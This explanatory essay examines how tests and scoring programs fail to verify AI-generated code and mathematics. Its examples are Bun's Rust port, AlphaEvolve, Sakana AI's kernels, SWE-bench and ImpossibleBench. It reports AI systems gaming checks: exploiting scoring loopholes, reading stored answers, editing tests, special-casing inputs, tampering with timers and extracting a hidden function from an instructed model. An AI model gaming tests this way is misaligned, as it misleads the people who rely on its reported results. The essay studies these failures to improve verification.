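Sumner asked for a mechanical, file-by-file translation so that reviewers could read each Rust file next to its Zig original. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every change and looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read many of the files himself.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, so they work the same way whichever language Bun is written in. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner merged the port on May 14, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests to make the suite pass.

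These tests compare Bun's behaviour with results stored in the test files. They do not run the old and new versions side by side, so they miss any difference in behaviour that nobody had thought to test. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes four:

| Where the fault was | Zig version | Rust port |
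|---|---|---|
| A check that also registered a file for live reloading | Ran in every build | Missing from release builds, so live reloading failed in some projects |
| Text in two-byte units with one byte left over | Ignored the last byte | Crashed |
| Number of long file names that Bun could store | About 8.4 million | 270,272, because Claude had left a placeholder value in the code |
| Colour codes in printed text | Handled before package names were inserted | Handled afterwards, so the name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

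The first of these faults did not occur in debug builds, the versions programmers use to look for errors, so no number of tests on a debug build could have found it.

Nineteen known faults is few for a program of this size. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. But the 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. The first stable release came out on August 20, and in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen criticised the team for repeatedly missing its announced release dates.

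More faults appeared after that. The notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026), released two weeks later, label at least 14 of the bugs they fix as regressions in version 1.4.0. One made some web requests time out too early. Another stopped Bun from deleting folders in the way some packages needed. The notes do not identify which regressions came from the port. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists many new features and more than 2,900 fixes in the same release, any of which could also have introduced errors.

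Bun's team compared a later port with its original more directly. In October, Bun added a TypeScript type checker, which Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, describes as a port of Microsoft's typescript-go. It passes all 51,210 of Microsoft's conformance tests, but Sumner did not think this was enough for such a complex program. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects and ran both tools on each. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. On one project, the two tools agreed on all 596 errors.

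This method is called *differential testing*. It needs no stored answers, because the old program supplies the right output for any input testers think of or generate. The misconfigured projects were a good choice because they produce errors that are rare in well-kept projects.

### Old bugs, deliberate changes and new features

A perfect copy of a program includes its mistakes. Bun's Zig code contained an off-by-one error in the list that stores long file names, and Claude translated it into Rust. On Mac and Linux, the error could have made the old version write past the end of a block of memory. Rust checks the position first, so the new version crashed instead. A validator like Alive2 might accept this difference, since the original's behaviour was undefined in that case. Users noticed the error only because the port lowered the limit on file names, which made the error much easier to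 trigger.

Copying an existing program can preserve behavior that nobody has written down. gambiconf reports that, while working on a Game Boy Advance game from 2001, Claude Code found a hidden feature that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. A byte-for-byte copy has to include that feature, even though a specification written from the manual would have left it out.

Some differences are improvements. One of Bun's tests used a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected Bun to report an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. The old program's limit was an accident, and someone had to decide that the new behaviour was acceptable.

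Fixing a security flaw also means departing from the original. Before version 1.4.1, Bun could check a website's security certificate against a name supplied with the request instead of the name in the web address. In programs that forward requests from strangers, a stranger could choose that name. Version 1.4.1 uses the name in the web address. This correction would fail a test for equivalence with the old version, so developers have to list the intended changes and check them separately.

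A new feature has no old behaviour to compare with, but sometimes another program can serve as the reference. Bun aims to be a replacement for Node.js, the most common program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests than version 1.3 did. Bun's new image-processing functions have no counterpart in Node, so the team had to decide what those functions should do.

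## What happens when the check is a test suite or a numerical score?

Bun's test suite missed at least 19 faults in the Rust port, but those faults were accidents. An automated search that keeps whatever passes selects for faults that the tests miss, because it keeps any wrong program that passes along with the correct ones. Those faults can include kinds that the test writer never considered. When an AI system earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

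Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises leap years and supplies four tests: 2000 and 2024 are leap years, while 1900 and 2023 are not. This function passes all four:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The function is wrong about 2028 and every other leap year. For the years 1 to 9,999 there are 2⁹⁹⁹⁹ possible yes-or-no functions. Each test rules out half of the remaining functions, so four tests leave 2⁹⁹⁹⁵, only one of which is right. Such tests are still useful in ordinary work, because people trying to write a leap-year function hardly ever write one of the wrong functions that pass.

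The same tests can be reliable for a programmer but unreliable for a search. Suppose a test suite passes one in every 1,000 wrong programs. If a programmer's first attempt is right 90% of the time, more than 99.9% of the attempts that pass are correct. But suppose a search tries 100,000 candidates, of which only one is right. About 100 wrong candidates also pass, so 99% of the programs that pass are wrong. An exact check such as the Brent equations passes no wrong candidates, so it stays reliable however many the search tries.

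### AlphaEvolve and the gaps between sampled points

In 2025 four mathematicians and computer scientists tried AlphaEvolve, the system that found the 48-multiplication scheme, on 67 other mathematical problems. For each problem, someone had to write a program to score the candidates. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. But *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited loopholes in the scoring. In the paper's first experiment, it kept proposing highly irregular functions that the scoring program integrated inaccurately, which gave them impossibly high scores.

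Another problem asks how few triangles a large graph can have for a given edge density, which is the share of vertex pairs joined by an edge. AlphaEvolve had to describe 100 graphs. The scoring program plotted each graph as a point, with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis. It then connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve had to make this area as small as possible.

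AlphaEvolve soon scored better than the proven optimum. It had placed its points so that the straight lines between them cut off as much of the true curve as possible. The curve bulges upwards between certain corners, so a straight line from one corner to the next runs below it. For example, a graph with half of all pairs joined need not contain any triangles, and with two-thirds joined the minimum share of triangles is 2/9. Halfway between these points, the straight line is at 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119.

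The new scoring program fixed this by assuming that the curve was as high as it could be between the supplied points. It calculated that height from two facts: as the share of joined pairs rises, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. Halfway between the two corners, the height is 0.222, so AlphaEvolve could lower its score there only by supplying a better graph. The search then converged on the right curve.

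Other loopholes came from rounding. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. In the blog post *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025), Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, describes an early attempt to find a counterexample. The checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many vertices in almost the same place. The published version of the experiment divides each error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding the vertices together no longer helps. With that score, AlphaEvolve found no counterexample.

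Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic for such checkers. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it does nothing about the gaps between sampled points. Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and a checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.51)(x − 0.59) passes, because it equals 0.0009 at 0.5 and 0.6 and is larger at the other nine points. Yet at 0.55 it is −0.0016. *Interval arithmetic* closes the gaps by calculating with whole ranges of numbers:

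1. For x between 0.6 and 0.7, the first factor is between 0.09 and 0.19 and the second is between 0.01 and 0.11. The product is at least 0.0009, so the function is positive on the whole range.
2. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the same calculation only shows that the product is between −0.0081 and 0.0009. The checker cannot accept this range, so it splits it into smaller ones.
3. For x between 0.55 and 0.56, the product is between −0.002 and −0.0012. The function is therefore negative there, and the checker rejects it.

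A careful implementation also rounds the ends of each range outwards. It may then fail to confirm some correct functions, but it never accepts a wrong one.

Georgiev and colleagues took similar care with the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. When scoring a shape, they counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the journey, not just at sampled moments. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, AlphaEvolve found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

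A small error can be acceptable if a theorem shows that it can be removed. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. The numerical solution had tiny overlaps, but Georgiev and colleagues could prove that overlaps this small can be removed. No similar theorem shows that the error in the 20-term approximation for 3×3 matrices can be removed.

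AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication schemes came from the same kind of search but needed none of these repairs, because any scheme that satisfies the Brent equations is correct.

Some numerical scores are almost as safe. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) gives the example of packing equal circles into a square of side 1. The searcher supplies only the centres, and the scoring program works out the largest radius that fits. With centres at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), the sides of the square allow a radius of 0.25 and the distance between the centres allows 0.354, so the score is 0.25. Any list of centres in the square gives a real packing with the reported radius, apart from rounding.

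Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each harder problem and closed loopholes between runs. He points out that changing the scoring program changes the meaning of the experiment. Closing loopholes this way fixes only the ones someone notices, and an impossible score is much easier to notice when the optimum is known, as it was for the triangles.

A program can also fail outside its tests without exploiting any loophole. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n×n grid while leaving one square in each row and column uncovered. Georgiev and colleagues scored AlphaEvolve's programs only on perfect-square values of n. AlphaEvolve found a program that was optimal for those values but unreliable for others.

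### Speed-ups that were not real

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write such programs. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks.

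Outsiders soon tested the published kernels. One that Sakana AI had listed as about 150 times faster was actually about three times slower. The company acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness test. The evaluation had left the right answer in memory, where a kernel could read it without doing the calculation. Sakana AI tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its results. This one result does not show that all the other kernels were slow, but the original range was no longer good evidence.

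Even a sound test for correctness would not have fixed every problem. One task in KernelBench, the task collection Sakana AI used, adjusts a set of numbers so that their average is zero and later takes their average, so the answer is essentially zero for every input. A kernel that immediately returns zero is correct and extremely fast, but its speed doesn't measure how well the system writes kernels.

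AlphaTensor's speed rewards were safer because the system timed only schemes that had already passed its exact test.

### Patches that pass

SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI coding systems, gives a system a bug report from a real open-source project and runs some of the project's tests on the *patch*, the code change the system proposes. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu examined patches from three systems. They found that 7.8% of the patches had counted as correct although they failed the project's full test suite. They also generated new tests to compare passing patches with the developers' own fixes, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A different fix can still be right, but on inspection at least 28.6% of the patches that behaved differently were wrong. Together, these flaws had raised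 the reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

Passing the tests is a much weaker standard for code than being ready to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked some maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. It reported in March 2026 that they would have rejected about half. Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written. The patches came from systems of 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may do better, and the AI had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

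These patches may all have been honest attempts. *Truthgate* (2026) points to a further weakness in benchmarks like SWE-bench, which run the tests on the files that the AI leaves behind. An AI can therefore try to pass by changing the test environment. In the terms used for proofs, the trusted base includes files that the untrusted searcher can edit.

### Tasks with no honest solution

It is often hard to tell a gamed test from an honest mistake. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, in some cases by interfering with the timer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes such behaviour easier to measure by using tasks that cannot be solved honestly. It takes 103 contest-style problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench and changes their tests to contradict the written description. In one version,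 a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests require different answers for the same input.

Models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passed must have broken these instructions, for example by editing the tests or treating the tested inputs as special cases.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested newer models on similar programming problems. In some experiments, a model could see code that other AI agents had submitted, marked as accepted or rejected. The table shows selected results from both studies.

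| Model | Situation | Share that gamed the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Contest-style problem, one wrong test | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench task, one wrong test | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench task, contradictory tests | 54% |
| GPT-5 | The same, with a way to stop and ask for human help | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | Working alone | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
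| GPT-5.6 Luna | Shown one gamed solution marked as accepted | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Shown a gamed solution marked as accepted | 0 of 84 |

A model's rate depends heavily on the situation. On the contest-style problems with contradictory tests, replacing loose instructions with strict ones cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Giving models a way to stop cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 on SWE-bench tasks from 49% to 12%, but it worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. These measures change what the model tries to do, but the tests remain just as easy to game, so a model that ignores its instructions can still exploit them.

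Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw a gamed solution, which is good evidence about one model on one kind of task. But in another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied gamed code far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the results do not support a general ranking of the companies.

Impossible tasks measure a willingness to game tests, but not how often this happens when an honest solution exists. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 solvable tasks, from a small parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests used those features in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might need both in one query.

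Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap tended to grow with program size, though size explained only part of the variation. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several cases widened it.

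Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database can also make mistakes in how its features work together. But some cases are almost certainly reward hacking. Like the leap-year function above, one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" recognised the test programs and looked up the expected results instead of compiling anything.

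### Do better tests make the check sound?

Hiding the tests stops a searcher from tailoring a program to them. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, it cut the success rate on impossible tasks to almost zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks, though they could still write special cases for the inputs they saw. Some evaluations restrict access to more than the test files. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), for example, uses a sandbox with limited permissions for 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. These restrictions make it more certain that a program really passed the tests, but not that the tests were sufficient.

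Hidden tests do not guarantee that a program is correct either. A program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 hidden tests drawn at random. Passing can show that errors are probably rare, but not that there are none. This assurance weakens if the search receives its hidden-test score after each attempt and keeps the best program, because it is then partly optimising for those tests.

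*Property-based testing* checks general rules on many generated inputs, so it needs no list of right answers. Leap years repeat every 400 years, so a test could pick random years and check that the function gives the same answer for year y and year y + 400. The function given earlier fails because it accepts 2000 and rejects 2400. But a function that accepts a year whenever its remainder after division by 400 is 0 or 24 passes this test and all four original ones, even though it wrongly rejects 2028. The extra rule eliminates many wrong functions, but not all of them. Even a rule that fully defines the right answer gives certainty only for the inputs tested, unless a further argument covers the rest.

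Software can also generate more tests of the ordinary kind if a trusted solution supplies the answers. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. Programs that also passed the new tests could still contain errors.

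A second AI model can read the code and look for special cases that no test would trigger. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as reviewers, the models caught 86–89% of the gamed solutions to contest-style problems, but only 42–65% of those to SWE-bench tasks. Some of the solutions they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as a need to stay compatible with older software. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments approved only one of 172 gamed solutions. Even so, 59 of 172 agents gamed the test after seeing another agent's attempt, which was nearly always marked as rejected.

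One mistake in 172 is an excellent record for a reviewer who sees each piece of work once, but it is much less reassuring when a search can keep trying. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of a mistake, the probability that at least one of 1,000 gamed solutions would get through is 99.7%. A search can also find what the reviewer wrongly accepts. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve's programs had to guess a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model, which had instructions not to reveal it. The search found questions that made the model reveal the function, and the best programs then optimised how quickly they could do this.

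These remedies make it harder for a wrong program to pass, but none makes it impossible. How much that matters depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning work to the company's computers recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. A measured gain is reasonable evidence for such a rule, because a poor choice mainly wastes computing time. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. An error there could produce wrong answers in every chip that contained the circuit, so the change had to pass separate verification regardless of its score.
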